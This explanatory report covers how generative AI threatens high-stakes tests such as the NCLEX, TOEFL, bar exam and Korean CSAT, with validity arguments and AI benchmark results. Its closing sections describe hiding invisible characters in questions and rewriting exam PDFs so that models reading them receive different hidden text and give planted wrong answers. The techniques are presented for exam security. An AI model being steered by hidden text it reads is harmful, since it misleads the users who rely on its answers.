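# Generative AI and high-stakes tests: the threat to exam integrity and how test providers can respond

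## How high-stakes tests work and where AI threatens them

A high-stakes test is one whose result decides something important for the test taker, such as university admission, a professional licence or a visa. Universities, regulators and governments rely on these tests because they cannot examine every applicant themselves. Generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video on request, has made that reliance riskier. ChatGPT brought such software to the general public in November 2022, and current systems can answer most of the questions on high-stakes tests. Test providers, the organisations that write, deliver, score and vouch for the tests, have responded with closer supervision, software meant to detect AI-written answers, redesigned questions and new kinds of task.

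A test's stakes depend on how its results are used. *Basic Concepts and Technical Considerations in Educational Assessment*, a Congressional Research Service primer for the US Congress, gives the example of a state exam at the end of high school, which is high-stakes if the diploma depends on it, while a classroom check on progress is low-stakes. The National Council on Measurement in Education, the American professional body for the field, uses a wider definition, under which a test is high-stakes if its results have important, direct consequences for individuals, programmes or institutions, so a school can have something at stake as well as its pupils.

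In a high-stakes test, the candidate usually pays the fee and wants to pass. The university, regulator or government that receives the score wants to be able to act on it without checking. The provider's test is worth the fee only as long as that institution trusts the score.

### From a draft question to a released score

The NCLEX, the American nursing licence exam, is a convenient test to follow from start to finish because its owner, the National Council of State Boards of Nursing (NCSBN), has published the process in detail. The NCSBN is a non-profit organisation of the state regulators who license nurses. Close to 314,000 people sat one of the exam's two versions in 2024.

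Test development begins with a study of the job. As NCSBN (2011) described it, a panel of nurses lists what newly licensed nurses do, and more than 12,000 of them receive a survey on how often they perform each activity and how much it matters for safe care. The answers shape the test plan, which sets each content area's share of the exam. The ability a test is meant to measure is called its construct, which here is fitness for entry-level nursing.

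Volunteer nurses then write the items, the individual questions or tasks on a test. Six to eight of them meet for four days, and they must support each correct answer with a textbook, a journal or a practice guideline. Editors check the drafts. A separate panel of nurses who work with beginners reviews them, and another panel looks for wording that some group of candidates might find insensitive.

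At this point nobody knows how hard the item is, so NCSBN includes it, unscored, in live exams until at least 400 US-trained, first-time candidates have answered it. Statisticians then estimate its difficulty, a step they call calibration. If the figures look sound and one more panel approves, the item enters the item bank, the stock from which the provider assembles its tests. Because all this work makes items expensive, providers use each one many times, which makes items worth stealing.

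Every three years, a panel estimates how many of 100 candidates would answer each item correctly, and NCSBN's directors consider those estimates when they set the pass mark, or cut score. Philip Dickison, NCSBN's chief executive, described this process in an interview with Hansen, Shanks and Guback (2024). He said educators generally think the test is too hard, while employers think it is too easy.

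On test day, candidates go to a test centre, where staff supervise them under the provider's rules. In NCSBN's 2011 account, staff checked each candidate's identity document and authorisation letter, took a photograph and a fingerprint, and scanned the veins of their palm. Cameras and microphones recorded the whole session. The provider scored each exam twice and sent the result to the state board, which wrote to the candidate within four weeks. NCSBN reports a pass or a fail instead of a score, because employers could misuse scores to choose between applicants. Candidates who fail also receive a summary of how they did in each content area. A provider that doubts a result can withhold it during an investigation, which is called a score hold.

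### The Rasch model and adaptive tests

To compare candidates who have answered different items, a provider needs a rule that connects ability, difficulty and the chance of a correct answer. NCSBN uses the Rasch model, the work of the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. It places candidates and items on one scale and gives the chance of a correct answer as

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

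The unit of the scale is the logit. When ability equals difficulty, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is 50%. A candidate one logit below an item's difficulty succeeds 27% of the time, since 1/(1 + e) is about 0.27. The chance is 73% at one logit above and 12% at two logits below. It depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty, so a strong candidate on a hard item can have the same chance as a weak candidate on an easy one.

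The NCLEX is also an adaptive test. After every answer, the computer re-estimates the candidate's ability and looks for an item that the candidate should have an even chance of getting right, within the quotas of the test plan and excluding any item a repeat candidate saw in the past year. Items at even odds are the most informative. Under the Rasch model, an item contributes information equal to P × (1 − P), where P is the candidate's probability of answering correctly. This peaks at 0.25 when P is one half and falls to about 0.20 when P is 27%. A hundred items at even odds give an ability estimate with a standard error of 0.2 logits. For most candidates, the exam stops as soon as the computer is 95% certain that their ability is above or below the pass mark. Candidates very close to the pass mark continue to the maximum length, and the final estimate decides whether they pass.

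The model doesn't account for lucky guesses, although anyone who picks at random among four options is right a quarter of the time. It also assumes that all items separate strong candidates from weak ones equally well. NCSBN monitors how well the answers fit the model, and since April 2023 has used an extension that allows partial credit. Most importantly, the formula includes only the candidate's ability and the item's difficulty, so the computer counts any help from another person or a tool as the candidate's own ability.

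### Where candidates sit the test

Proctoring, called invigilation in Britain, is the supervision of candidates during a test. It is strictest in test centres, where staff are in the room and check identity in person, and candidates use the provider's equipment. Remote proctoring uses cameras, microphones and software to supervise candidates who are elsewhere, usually at home. Unsupervised tests are common in recruitment. According to Clevry, a company that sells recruitment tests, unsupervised testing over the web became the norm in many regions despite early fears of cheating.

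*Remotely delivered language assessment*, by Lee, Isbell and Kremmel, ranks six kinds of remote proctoring. A live proctor assisted by AI software ranks highest, followed by a live proctor alone. Next come recordings that people review afterwards, with or without software, then software with no human involved, and finally just a promise from the candidate to follow the rules. The home version of the IELTS English test, introduced in 2022, is in the top category. A member of staff checks the candidate's identity and has them show the whole room to the camera, and a proctor then watches live while software flags suspicious behaviour. The paper advises that a test centre may often be the better choice for high-stakes uses. This advice carries some weight because Cambridge, which published the paper in April 2026, sells both home and centre tests.

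Remote tests have existed since the 1990s, when some providers tested spoken language by telephone. The Covid-19 pandemic made them common within weeks. On 23 March 2020, ETS (2020), the American organisation behind the TOEFL English test and the GRE graduate admission test, announced home versions of both, with live proctors from the company ProctorU. The first home TOEFL sittings took place three days later. ETS's *Now Available Worldwide* (2020), released on 2 April, expanded the offer from nine countries and regions to the whole world. BUILA's *ETS rolls out TOEFL iBT Special Home Edition Test* (2020), a notice to British university recruiters, lists mainland China and Iran as the exceptions for the TOEFL. The LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, went remote domestically in May 2020 and abroad that October.

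Nursing kept its exam in test centres. In NCSBN's *The Necessity of Innovation* (2025), Dickison recalled three months of round-the-clock work to have the centres classed as critical infrastructure and reopened, while new nurses waited to join a health system that badly needed them. NCSBN has since been developing an online exam, but as of November 2025 it had set no launch date and had ruled out 2026. Dickison's reason was that existing remote exams "don't meet our standard for security and integrity".

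Other providers kept the home option after the centres reopened. According to ABA Journal's *LSAT moves to in-person testing in August after China cheating scandal*, 39% of the 26,559 people who took the LSAT in August 2025 did so remotely, though its provider brought most candidates back to centres a year later. Some providers are still moving towards remote testing. The Kansas Behavioral Sciences Regulatory Board's *ASWB to Begin Piloting Online Proctoring for Licensing Examinations* (2026) describes a pilot of online proctoring for social work licensing exams, starting on 23 March 2026. Eligible candidates include those who live 100 miles or more from a test centre.

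### Four threats

Tests faced security threats long before AI. In 2011, NCSBN treated any security breach as a possible threat to every other argument for its exam's validity, meaning how well evidence supports the way people interpret and use scores. It was concerned about stand-in candidates and candidates who knew the items beforehand. The industry's current worries are generative AI, smart glasses and deepfakes, according to *Future-ready assessment security starts with better questions* (Dalrymple, 2026). Dalrymple, the security chief of ETS and PSI, which sell tests and proctoring, doubts that these are the most important things to ask about, since another technology will soon follow. That caution is fair, but AI has changed the economics of cheating in ways that differ from one threat to the next.

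**Help during the test.** Candidates have always smuggled in notes, and for remote tests Lee and colleagues mention hidden earpieces, second devices out of the camera's view and people who supply answers from outside the room. A human helper has to know the subject, be available during the test and keep quiet afterwards. An AI system does the same work in seconds, for little or no money, in almost any subject. Random item order and adaptive delivery made copying from a neighbour nearly useless, but they don't protect against AI, which can answer items that nobody has seen before.

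The Rasch model gives a rough estimate of how much AI help can inflate a score. Suppose a candidate takes an adaptive test and gets correct answers from an AI system on a quarter of the items, spread at random. The computer raises the difficulty until the candidate gets half of all items right. That happens when the candidate's own success rate on the remaining items is one in three, because 0.25 + 0.75 × 1/3 = 0.5. At that rate, the items are about 0.7 logits above the candidate's real ability, so the test overstates ability by the same amount, which is more than three times the standard error of a hundred-item test. A longer test would reduce the standard error but not the overstatement. With help on half of the items, the estimate would climb until the bank ran out of harder ones.

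In **impersonation**, someone else sits the test in the candidate's name. NCSBN thought this unlikely at its centres because they take fingerprints and palm scans, against which a synthetic face is of little use. At home, identity checks rely largely on a document and a camera image. Lee and colleagues warn that generative AI has made convincing fake audio and video increasingly feasible, which could undermine remote identity checks where safeguards are weak, though they do not count cases. AI mainly makes impersonation more convincing. A stand-in once needed to resemble the candidate or have a good forged document, but software can now supply the face and voice.

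**Theft and imitation of items.** NCSBN found preknowledge, where a candidate has seen live items before the test, the more plausible danger. It paid two security firms to search the internet for its items and withdrew those its experts judged compromised. Its research on how well candidates remember items suggested that only a very organised effort could steal enough of them to matter. At the time, people had to collect, sort and complete the remembered fragments by hand. AI can now do much of that work. It can also turn a few samples into hundreds of close imitations, which are harmless practice material unless they follow live items so closely that they amount to a leak.

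Providers can use the same tools to write items faster. Hao, Davier and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming Assessment*, saw great promise for AI to improve efficiency but raised concerns about validity, fairness and test security. Faster drafting does not shorten the pretest, however, and NCSBN still needs 400 human answers per item. If some of those answers had AI help, the item will look easier than it is, and later candidates who answer it unaided will earn less credit than they deserve.

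**Change in the ability worth testing.** The abilities a test should measure can change without anyone cheating, and this threat also predates AI. More than a decade ago, the chair of NCSBN's exam committee asked whether the NCLEX was measuring the right things. NCSBN hired 12 scientists, who observed nurses at work and took about 2,500 pages of notes. Roughly 65% of what nurses did required communication, problem-solving and clinical judgment, but Dickison told Hansen and colleagues that very few of the existing items measured clinical judgment. NCSBN responded with new item types and case studies, and more than 800,000 candidates took part in the trials.

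AI raises the same question for many professions at once. If lawyers or translators now write their first drafts with AI, a test of unaided drafting may measure a skill that matters less at work than it did. But that skill may also be what they need to catch the AI's mistakes. A provider who takes the first view will want AI-permitted tasks, in which candidates may use AI under stated conditions, while one who takes the second will prohibit AI. Either choice takes time to carry out. NCSBN needed almost ten years to get from its committee's question to the new exam, which launched in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release.

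## What a test score claims and which claims AI weakens

A university that requires an English test uses the score to infer how applicants will cope with lectures, seminars and essays, which it cannot observe in advance. Michael Kane, an American researcher on educational measurement, described such reasoning as a chain of inferences and argued that each link needs its own evidence. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) lists the links as scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and decision.

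Suppose an applicant writes an essay in the test and scores 25 out of 30 for writing, and the university requires 24. The scoring link, from the essay to the 25, holds if the raters or the scoring software apply suitable criteria without bias and the applicant wrote the essay under the test's conditions. The generalisation link runs from this essay to others like it, so the applicant should get roughly 25 on another topic next month. People's results vary a good deal from task to task, so a dependable score takes many tasks.

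Extrapolation is the inference from an applicant's test essays to the essays they would write at university. A score of 25 is supposed to mean that the applicant can write acceptable coursework in English. The decision link connects that belief to an offer of a place, and it depends on whether 24 is a sensible cut-off and whether the consequences of using it are acceptable.

Extrapolation was already the weakest of these claims before AI. Gui (2026), in *When the Target Domain Changes*, cites a study at a large British university in which Duolingo English Test scores predicted some postgraduate results, but predicted results weakly or not at all for some groups of undergraduates. In another study, how closely IELTS and TOEFL scores tracked university grades depended on the test and the discipline.

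Providers sometimes use a longer chain. Researchers making the case for the redesigned TOEFL added three links, which Burstein and LaFlair (2024) summarise in *Where Assessment Validation and Responsible AI Meet*. Domain definition is the assumption that test tasks call on abilities that matter at university. Explanation is the assumption that English, and not something else, accounts for the performance. Utilisation is the assumption that scores are meaningful to the people who use them and that the test has a good effect on teaching. Burstein and LaFlair, who work for Duolingo, stress that the links build on one another, so good evidence for later assumptions cannot make up for a lack of support for an earlier one.

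### Secret help breaks the scoring link

Suppose the applicant secretly has an AI system write the essay. The raters may score it correctly, because the essay deserves its 25. But the score is no longer evidence of what the applicant can do, so the university's inferences from it fail too. Measurement researchers call this construct-irrelevant easiness, where something other than the tested ability makes a task easier for some candidates. Cheating is a classic source of it.

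The later links can still appear sound. An applicant who uses the same AI system at two sittings will probably get similar marks both times, so the usual consistency statistics could be excellent even though they describe the AI's performance. Scores could even keep correlating with university grades if the student goes on to use AI for coursework. Stable scores and good predictions therefore do not prove that candidates worked alone, and a provider needs evidence about the sitting itself.

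Dawson, Bearman and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Validity matters more than cheating* that educators should treat cheating as one threat to validity among several, without moralising. For a test provider, this means that a candidate's intentions do not affect how far a score can be trusted. Someone who honestly believed that the rules allowed a writing assistant produces evidence as unreliable as someone who set out to deceive. Security measures can also make scores wrong, for example when a supervision rule unsettles disabled candidates so badly that they perform below their ability.

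Their article is about university courses, though, where students do not usually compete for a fixed number of passes. In many high-stakes tests candidates do compete for them, so someone who passes by cheating takes a pass from another candidate.

### What honest candidates lose

Suppose 1,000 people compete for 100 university places, which go to the highest scorers. If nobody cheats, the average chance of a place is 10%. If 50 people cheat and all get in, the other 950 compete for the remaining 50 places, and an honest candidate's average chance falls to 5.3%. Cheating by 5% of the candidates therefore nearly halves the honest candidates' chances, and half of the new students hold scores they did not earn.

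Cheating also harms some honest candidates much more than others, which the average doesn't show. If the 50 cheaters come evenly from the whole field, about five of them would have won a place honestly, so cheating takes places from 45 honest candidates. If the test ranks people without error, these are the candidates who stand 51st to 95th among the honest. The top 50 still get in, and those below 95th would have missed out anyway. The 45 in between lose places they were certain to win, without ever knowing why.

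The loss depends on how many people cheat successfully. With ten successful cheats instead of 50, the honest candidate's chance is 90 in 990, or 9.1%. The loss also depends on places being limited. Dawson and colleagues discuss the objection that, under a fixed standard, one student's unearned grade should not affect anyone else's. That is right for a licence exam that passes everyone above a set mark, where a false pass mainly harms patients or clients and the reputation of the licence. But a university with a fixed English requirement may still raise it when too many applicants meet it. If undetected AI help has pushed scores up, honest applicants then need a higher score.

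### Construct drift

A student may take the English test without any help and then use AI every day at university. The score accurately records what the student did, and a proctor would have nothing to catch. But extrapolating from the score to the student's university writing is harder, because the test measured writing without AI and the student now writes with it.

Gui, who works at the testing company Measurement Incorporated, calls this problem AI-mediated construct drift in a July 2026 paper. It occurs when AI changes the abilities that people need in the real setting while the test's tasks, marking criteria and score interpretations stay tied to unaided performance. It differs from scores rising gradually or items becoming easier over the years, which providers already monitor, and it can occur even when the scale is steady. Raters can still agree with one another, and scores can still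 correlate with those from other English tests, because those tests are also tied to unaided performance. Only a new study of how students read, write and revise would reveal the drift.

Practice appears to have changed. *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (Ansari, 2026) cites British surveys in which almost all students use generative AI and most use it for assessed work. Ansari also coded 55 policy documents, mostly from universities and education bodies, and only four prohibit AI by default. This count is only a rough guide, because about ten of the documents are rules for journal authors and the sample leans towards Britain.

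Gui recommends making narrower claims about what English test scores mean. A report that shows only "Writing: 25/30" can lead admissions staff to read the score as general readiness for study, whereas a label such as "unaided academic English proficiency" describes what the test measured. In Gui's view, the tests still have some value, because a student who cannot follow a lecture or judge a paragraph without software will struggle whatever tools are available.

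Gui's second proposal is bounded AI mediation. The provider gives every candidate the same assistant, with the same model version, instructions and time limits, and decides in advance what it may do. It might explain a word, summarise a paragraph or point out that an argument is incoherent, but it would not write a thesis statement or a finished answer. The system logs every exchange. In Gui's sample task, candidates receive two academic texts, one with an AI-written summary containing two factual errors. They have to find and correct the errors, then write a short argument that draws on both texts. Markers would score the writing separately from the error-spotting and the candidate's use of the assistant.

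Compared with a ban, this would produce evidence about the kind of work students now do. It would also avoid a problem with open access, where the provider would have to compare a candidate who pays for the best model with one who has never used any. Gui proposes it for research and does not suggest that TOEFL or IELTS should adopt it now. The paper contains no new data and calls construct drift a hypothesis. Researchers could test it by giving the same people matched tasks with and without AI. If both versions ranked applicants in much the same order, drift would matter little for admissions, even if the unaided tasks looked dated.

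### The case for testing unaided ability

The argument for keeping AI out of the test has three premises:

1. Students need English of their own even when they work with AI, because they must judge whether a translation is plausible or whether a revision has changed their meaning.
2. Good performance with AI does not show that a person has this ability.
3. A controlled test without AI does show it, and on the same terms for everyone.

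A university that wants to know whether applicants have the ability should therefore test them without AI.

Few people dispute the need to be able to use English without AI, and Gui accepts it outright. The claim about performance with AI has some experimental support. Ansari cites a randomised trial with nearly 1,000 secondary-school maths students. Those with unguided access to AI did much better than the others in practice exercises, but worse on an unaided exam in the same session. The trial tested maths, not English, but it shows how much performance with AI can differ from performance without it.

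The premise about controlled tests is more vulnerable because it is true only while the control works. If candidates can evade a ban on AI, the provider receives a mix of scores from aided and unaided work, with no label to tell them apart. The measured gaps between supervised and unsupervised scores are directly relevant to this premise.

A critic could also accept all three premises but object that unaided ability is necessary but not enough. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) tried to measure how ability with AI differs from ability alone. They analysed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with one of two AI models, GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. A statistical model that gave each person separate abilities for working alone and working with AI predicted new answers clearly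 better than a model with a single ability. The highest estimate of the correlation between the two abilities was 0.64, and at least 38% of the variation in ability with AI was unrelated to ability alone.

For an admissions office, a correlation of that size means an unaided test would get much of the ranking right and some of it wrong. People who did best alone were likely, though not certain, to do best with AI. AI also helped weaker people most and closed about 59% of the gap in skill, so an unaided score may exaggerate how far behind a weak applicant would be where everyone uses AI. However, none of the questions tested English, and the models are old. GPT-4o alone got 71% of the questions right. With a current system that gets nearly all of them right, what separates people could be quite different.

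### The case for testing ability with AI

The opposing argument starts from the setting in which people will use their skills:

1. A test should resemble the setting for which the university wants a prediction.
2. Students in that setting use AI, often with permission.
3. Working well with AI is partly a separate skill.
4. A test can measure that skill without mainly measuring the AI.

Xi (2025), in *Revisiting communicative competence in the age of AI*, argues that English tests should give candidates AI tools, using university admission as the example. Xi, who works at Hong Kong's public examinations authority, notes that universities generally let students use AI to polish style and coherence, and argues that tests of conventional skills alone will not identify the applicants most likely to cope. That goes further than the evidence. Xi has no data on which applicants succeed, and the correlation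 in Riedl and Weidmann's study suggests that a test of unaided skill would still provide a good deal of the information. Their result does support the weaker claim that such a test misses something.

The resemblance premise applies to everyone who studies at the university, but native speakers of English do not usually sit these tests. If providers add prompting and fact-checking to them, international students will have to prove skills that their native-speaking classmates also need but never have to demonstrate. Gui regards this as a serious fairness problem and would separate English with AI support from general readiness to work with AI, which concerns all students. Xi raises a related worry about candidates from poorer backgrounds, who have had less chance to practise with AI. Their scores could reflect that lack of practice more than their English.

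Xi's preferred design deals with part of this. Candidates write and submit a draft without help, then revise it with AI feedback, and the assessor sees both versions. In high-stakes tests, Xi would still allow beginners no tools, intermediate candidates only editing tools, and advanced candidates generative tools. When Xi wrote, no large-scale language test let candidates use even a spelling checker. Providers compete to make their tests convenient, and a test with AI tools would cost a lot to develop and justify.

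The hardest premise to establish is that a test can measure the person and not the AI. Tests have adapted to new tools before. The SAT, the American college admission test, has allowed calculators since 1994, and the US national assessment of school pupils classifies its maths questions by whether a calculator helps. But a candidate with a calculator still has to decide what to calculate. An AI assistant can often do the whole task, so a candidate may only paste in the question and submit the reply.

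Peh and colleagues, who are developing a commercial test of AI use, call the success rate of the best such shortcut an item's AI floor. If the floor is c, and candidates who cannot do the human part of the task fall back on the shortcut, then

P(pass) = c + (1 − c) × P(candidate can do the human part)

Suppose the AI's own reply would pass half the time, so the floor c is 0.5. A candidate with an even chance of doing the human part then passes 75% of the time. Because many of those passes come from the AI, the item gives only (1 − c)/(1 + c), or one third, of the information about that candidate that it would give with no floor. The provider would need three such items to match one with no floor. With a floor of 0.2, it would need one and a half times as many items as with no floor. As the floor approaches 1, nearly everyone passes and the item measures almost nothing.

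The floor also weakens generalisation because it changes when the provider updates the model, and it can change with small differences in a task's wording that don't matter to people. Peh and colleagues therefore treat a new model as a new version of the test, so the provider must measure every floor again and reconnect the old and new scales. Even with a single model, two candidates who type the same request can get different replies.

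Gui's bounded assistant should lower the floor because it refuses to write the answer. But a student's own assistant will usually write the answer, so the more a provider restricts the tool, the less the test resembles the setting that justified allowing AI. Until trials of AI-permitted tasks show that a provider can keep the floor low without losing that resemblance, English test providers can more easily defend an unaided score with a narrower label. A university course can combine supervised exams with open assignments, as Ansari recommends, but a test provider usually has a single sitting and would have to report two scores to support claims about both unaided and AI-assisted ability.

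## How well AI answers exam questions, including those designed to resist it

The choice between unaided tests and AI-permitted tasks depends partly on how much of a test AI can do. Researchers measure this by giving the exam to a model and marking its answers. The results show how much AI could help a candidate, but not how many candidates use it or whether supervision would stop them.

### The bar exam result of 2023

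In March 2023, OpenAI launched GPT-4 and announced that it had passed a simulated bar exam, the licensing exam for American lawyers, with a score around the top 10% of test takers. The Uniform Bar Exam, which OpenAI used, is worth 400 points, half from 200 multiple-choice questions and half from six essays and two practical writing tasks. GPT-4 reportedly scored 298, with 158 for multiple choice and 140 for writing.

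Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, tried to find out which candidates OpenAI had compared GPT-4 with to get its percentile. The examiners publish no percentiles for this exam, and OpenAI did not explain its figure. The figure roughly matches a chart from a February sitting in Illinois, but most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July, and they score lower than other candidates. On the chart for a July sitting, GPT-4's score is at about the 68th percentile.

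Even in July, about 23% of candidates are retaking the exam. Martínez therefore estimated GPT-4's rank among first-timers, assuming their scores are normally distributed. Their mean score is about 287.6, and the percentiles in the paper imply a standard deviation of about 35 points. GPT-4's score of 298 is 0.3 standard deviations above that mean, at the 62nd percentile. About 31% of first-timers score below 270, the most common pass mark, so GPT-4 beats (62 − 31) / (100 − 31), or 45%, of those who pass. On the writing half alone, it beats only 15% of them.

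The writing score is also the less certain part of the 298. When Martínez repeated the multiple-choice test 50 times, GPT-4 got 75.6% of the answers right, close to the original 75.7%, but the essay marks are harder to check. Official markers train, work from a detailed rubric and first mark 30 sample essays blind to align their standards. The lawyers who marked GPT-4's essays reported no rubric and no training in bar exam marking. They compared the essays with published good answers from Maryland, without knowing what marks those answers had received, and their first round of marking was not blind. According to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*, the original researchers reject the lower ranking.

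The wording of the prompt also affects scores. When Martínez gave GPT-4 a bare instruction, it answered 70.9% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. With a tailored instruction that included sample questions and answers, it got 79.5%. These scores correspond to the 70th and 95th percentiles of July candidates, so a single reported score can fail to show how widely a model's results vary with the prompt.

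A candidate who cheats only needs to pass, though, not to rank highly. GPT-4 scored 158 on multiple choice, so it needed only 112 from writing to reach a pass mark of 270. Martínez's estimates put that writing score at about the 4th percentile of first-time test takers. GPT-4 would have failed only if the markers had overrated its essays by more than 28 points. The re-estimate weakens the claim that GPT-4 wrote like a good lawyer, but it does little to reassure a test provider.

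### The Korean entrance exam, 2024 to 2026

South Korea's College Scholastic Ability Test, which about half a million people take each November, avoids most of these disputes. Most questions are multiple choice or have a numerical answer, and the state institute that runs the exam publishes the questions and the key on the day of the exam. Researchers can therefore test models before any developer could have used the questions in training.

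In *ChatGPT and Gemini participated in the Korean College Scholastic Ability Test*, Ga and Chang (2025) tested three models that were current in May 2025 on the Earth Science I exam from November 2024. The exam has 20 questions with five options each and relies heavily on maps, graphs and diagrams. Each model took it in three forms. The table shows the scores out of 50.

| Form of the paper | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
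|---|---|---|---|
| Each whole page as one image | 4 | 7 | 14 |
| Each question as one image | 9 | 8 | 28 |
| Typed text with separate figures | 10 | 11 | 34 |

Someone who guesses every answer scores 10 on average, with a standard deviation of about 4.6, so the two weaker models did no better than guessing in any form. Gemini 2.5 Pro doubled its score when it received each question separately. Ga and Chang concluded that the page layout had limited its score more than the science had.

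They then classified the 36 wrong answers from the third form, where poor text recognition could no longer be the cause. In 43% of cases, the model had misread the figure, for example by taking a wrong value from a graph or misinterpreting the symbols in a diagram. Faulty reasoning accounted for 25%, invented facts or skipped steps for 17%, and misapplied concepts for 15%. All three models failed a question with a circular chart of typhoon winds in all three forms. On another question, which required checking a graph to see whether a rock would melt as it rose, GPT-4o skipped the graph, relied on a textbook fact about melting, and chose the wrong option. These percentages are rough, because they come from one subject and a small number of errors, and Gemini helped to draft the categories.

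A year after that exam, models already did much better in maths. Pyeon, Heo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the 2026 Korean CSAT Mathematics Exam*, typed up all 46 questions within two hours of their release in November 2025 and tested 24 models. Only OpenAI's GPT-5 family reached 100 points, and only under some conditions. GPT-5's score ranged from 82.6 to 100 depending on how much reasoning it did. The small open model gpt-oss-20B scored 95.7 for about one US cent. Models did consistently better with typed text than with images of the questions, which fits Ga and Chang's finding.

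In November 2026, a developer at Soonchunhyang University tested many models on the new exam as soon as it was public. The developer typed in the text, attached the figures as images and allowed no search or calculator. *AI로 수능 풀었더니…GPT·제미나이 '만점', 한국 모델은* (이, 2026), a report for ZDNet Korea, gives the results. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 450 out of 450, with full marks in all 17 science and social studies subjects, including Earth Science I.

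Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 449.3. The developer averaged the 17 subjects and doubled the result, so missing one three-point question in one subject lowers the score by 3 × 2 / 17, or about 0.35 points. The two Claude models therefore probably missed a couple of questions out of several hundred. LG's K-EXAONE 2.5, the best Korean model, got full marks in maths but only 70.7 out of 100 in the science and social studies subjects. This was one person's unofficial test. The models ran with different settings and some could not take images, which may explain part of LG's lower score.

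The typed text and separate figures matched the easiest of Ga and Chang's three forms. In *It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math*, Jung (2026) uploaded the English reading and maths papers from the same exam, which is closer to what an ordinary user would do. The paid Claude Opus 5.5 answered all 74 questions correctly, in under five minutes by its own estimate. The free version of Perplexity got 71 right and left two blank because it could not read a chart and a function graph. The free version of ChatGPT got all the English questions right but only 32 of the 46 maths questions. Some free tools therefore still have the difficulties with figures that Ga and Chang traced, while the best models seem to have largely overcome them. The new models were not tested on the 2024 Earth Science paper in these studies, so the comparison is across different exam years.

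### Items built on images or interaction

AI-resistant items are test questions designed so that current AI systems answer them badly or cannot easily receive them. Ga and Chang proposed three designs based on the errors they found. The first uses an unusual diagram whose symbols encode a rule, so that reading values off an axis is not enough. The second requires a calculation and then an interpretation of the result. The third includes a wrong option that fits general textbook knowledge and can be ruled out only by checking the figure. Ga and Chang did not test these designs, and the full marks of 2026 suggest that the strongest models would now handle most of them.

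Resistance is also a matter of degree. A candidate gains from AI whenever the model is more likely to answer correctly than the candidate is. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 34 points in Earth Science I, but a student who would have scored 25 alone could have gained nine points by copying all its answers. Comparing word and graph problems on the ALEKS maths test is one way to look for such gains in real candidates' scores.

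Interactive items, in which a candidate moves objects or runs a simulation, are meant to hinder AI use in a different way. The question changes with every step, so a candidate has to keep giving the AI new information and carrying out its replies. The Korean studies used static questions, so they do not show how well this works. Testing it would require trials of oral and interactive tasks. The obstacle is smaller if the AI can see the screen and act on it without the candidate's help.

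### Altered text

Providers can also try to corrupt the text that reaches the model without changing what the candidate sees. Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, inserted invisible characters after every visible character of a question. Anyone who copies the question copies these too. A language model processes text in chunks, often whole words, and the invisible characters break these chunks into single letters.

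The researchers tested this on school maths problems. Qwen3-30B, an open Chinese model, got 95.6% right with clean text. Its accuracy fell to 57.5% with one invisible character after each visible one, 7% with two and 2.2% with three. The stronger DeepSeek-Reasoner got 94.4% with clean text, 88.5% with one inserted character and 70.6% with three. On a set of 100 programming problems, DeepSeek-Reasoner's score fell from 60.8 to 40.8 in the harshest condition.

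Within each family, larger models handled the altered text better than smaller ones. Newer models tend to be more capable, so the method may become less effective. It works better on longer text, though. When the researchers added a long, irrelevant introduction to each problem, Qwen3-30B's accuracy with one inserted character fell from 57.5% to 22.3%. The method might therefore protect a long reading passage better than a short question. But the study dates from October 2025 and covers only open models, so it gives no accuracy figures for the commercial systems that most candidates would use. It also tests only copied text, which is one of several ways a question can reach a model.

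### Local or personal context

Teachers can make questions harder for AI to answer by asking about a recent class discussion or a student's own work placement, which the model should have no information about. This is easy to do in a course, where the teacher knows what was discussed and can notice an invented placement.

This approach is harder to use in a high-stakes test. Candidates in different countries share no classroom, so the provider would have to include any local context in the question, where the AI can use it as well as the candidate can. Personal questions are difficult to mark because the provider usually cannot check whether an anecdote is true, and a model can produce a believable one. They are also difficult to compare, because the provider would have to show that a question about one person's experience is as hard as a question about another's.

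Keeping material from a model doesn't guarantee that it will fail either. 장 (2026) reported in *지문없이 문제만 보여줬는데도…AI, 수능 문제 다 맞혀냈다* that a South Korean newspaper, the Herald Business, gave an AI system four Korean-language questions without the literary text they refer to. It answered all four correctly by reasoning from the answer options. If each question has five options, the chance of guessing all four correctly is 1 in 625. However, four questions is a very small sample, and they had been public for a year, so they may have been in the system's training data. If the options did give the answers away, candidates could also have answered without reading the text, and the questions would be poor measures of reading even without AI.

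### Documents that trap or trace the model

*Integrity Shield* (Shekhar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes software from Arizona State University that tries to leave evidence of AI use as well as spoil the exam text for AI models. It is designed for instructors who hand out exams as PDF files. The instructor uploads the exam and the answer key, and the software chooses a wrong answer for each multiple-choice question, or a few telltale phrases for a long answer. It then rewrites the file so that it looks the same to a person but gives different text to software that reads it. A model that processes the file should either fail to answer or give the planted wrong answer. The instructor can later check how many of a student's answers match the planted ones.

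The researchers tested two versions on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models answered about 94% to 97% of questions correctly on unprotected exams and between 3% and 8% on protected ones. The stronger version left the models without usable answers on 92% to 94% of exams, and 91% to 93% of responses followed the planted signature. An earlier method, TrapDoc, blocked 85% to 89% of exams on three of the models but only 40.5% on Gemini. This difference shows how much such methods depend on the way a particular system reads files, which its developer can change at any time.

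The figures for Integrity Shield need some caution. The paper's abstract refers to 30 exams, but the body refers to ten. With ten exams and one attempt at each, the share of blocked exams could only be a multiple of 10%, so results such as 93.6% must involve repeated attempts or a count that the paper does not explain. The headline figures for blocking and tracing are also in tension, because a model that gives no usable answers leaves nothing to trace. If the tracing figure covers only the exams that were not blocked, it covers a small part of the test.

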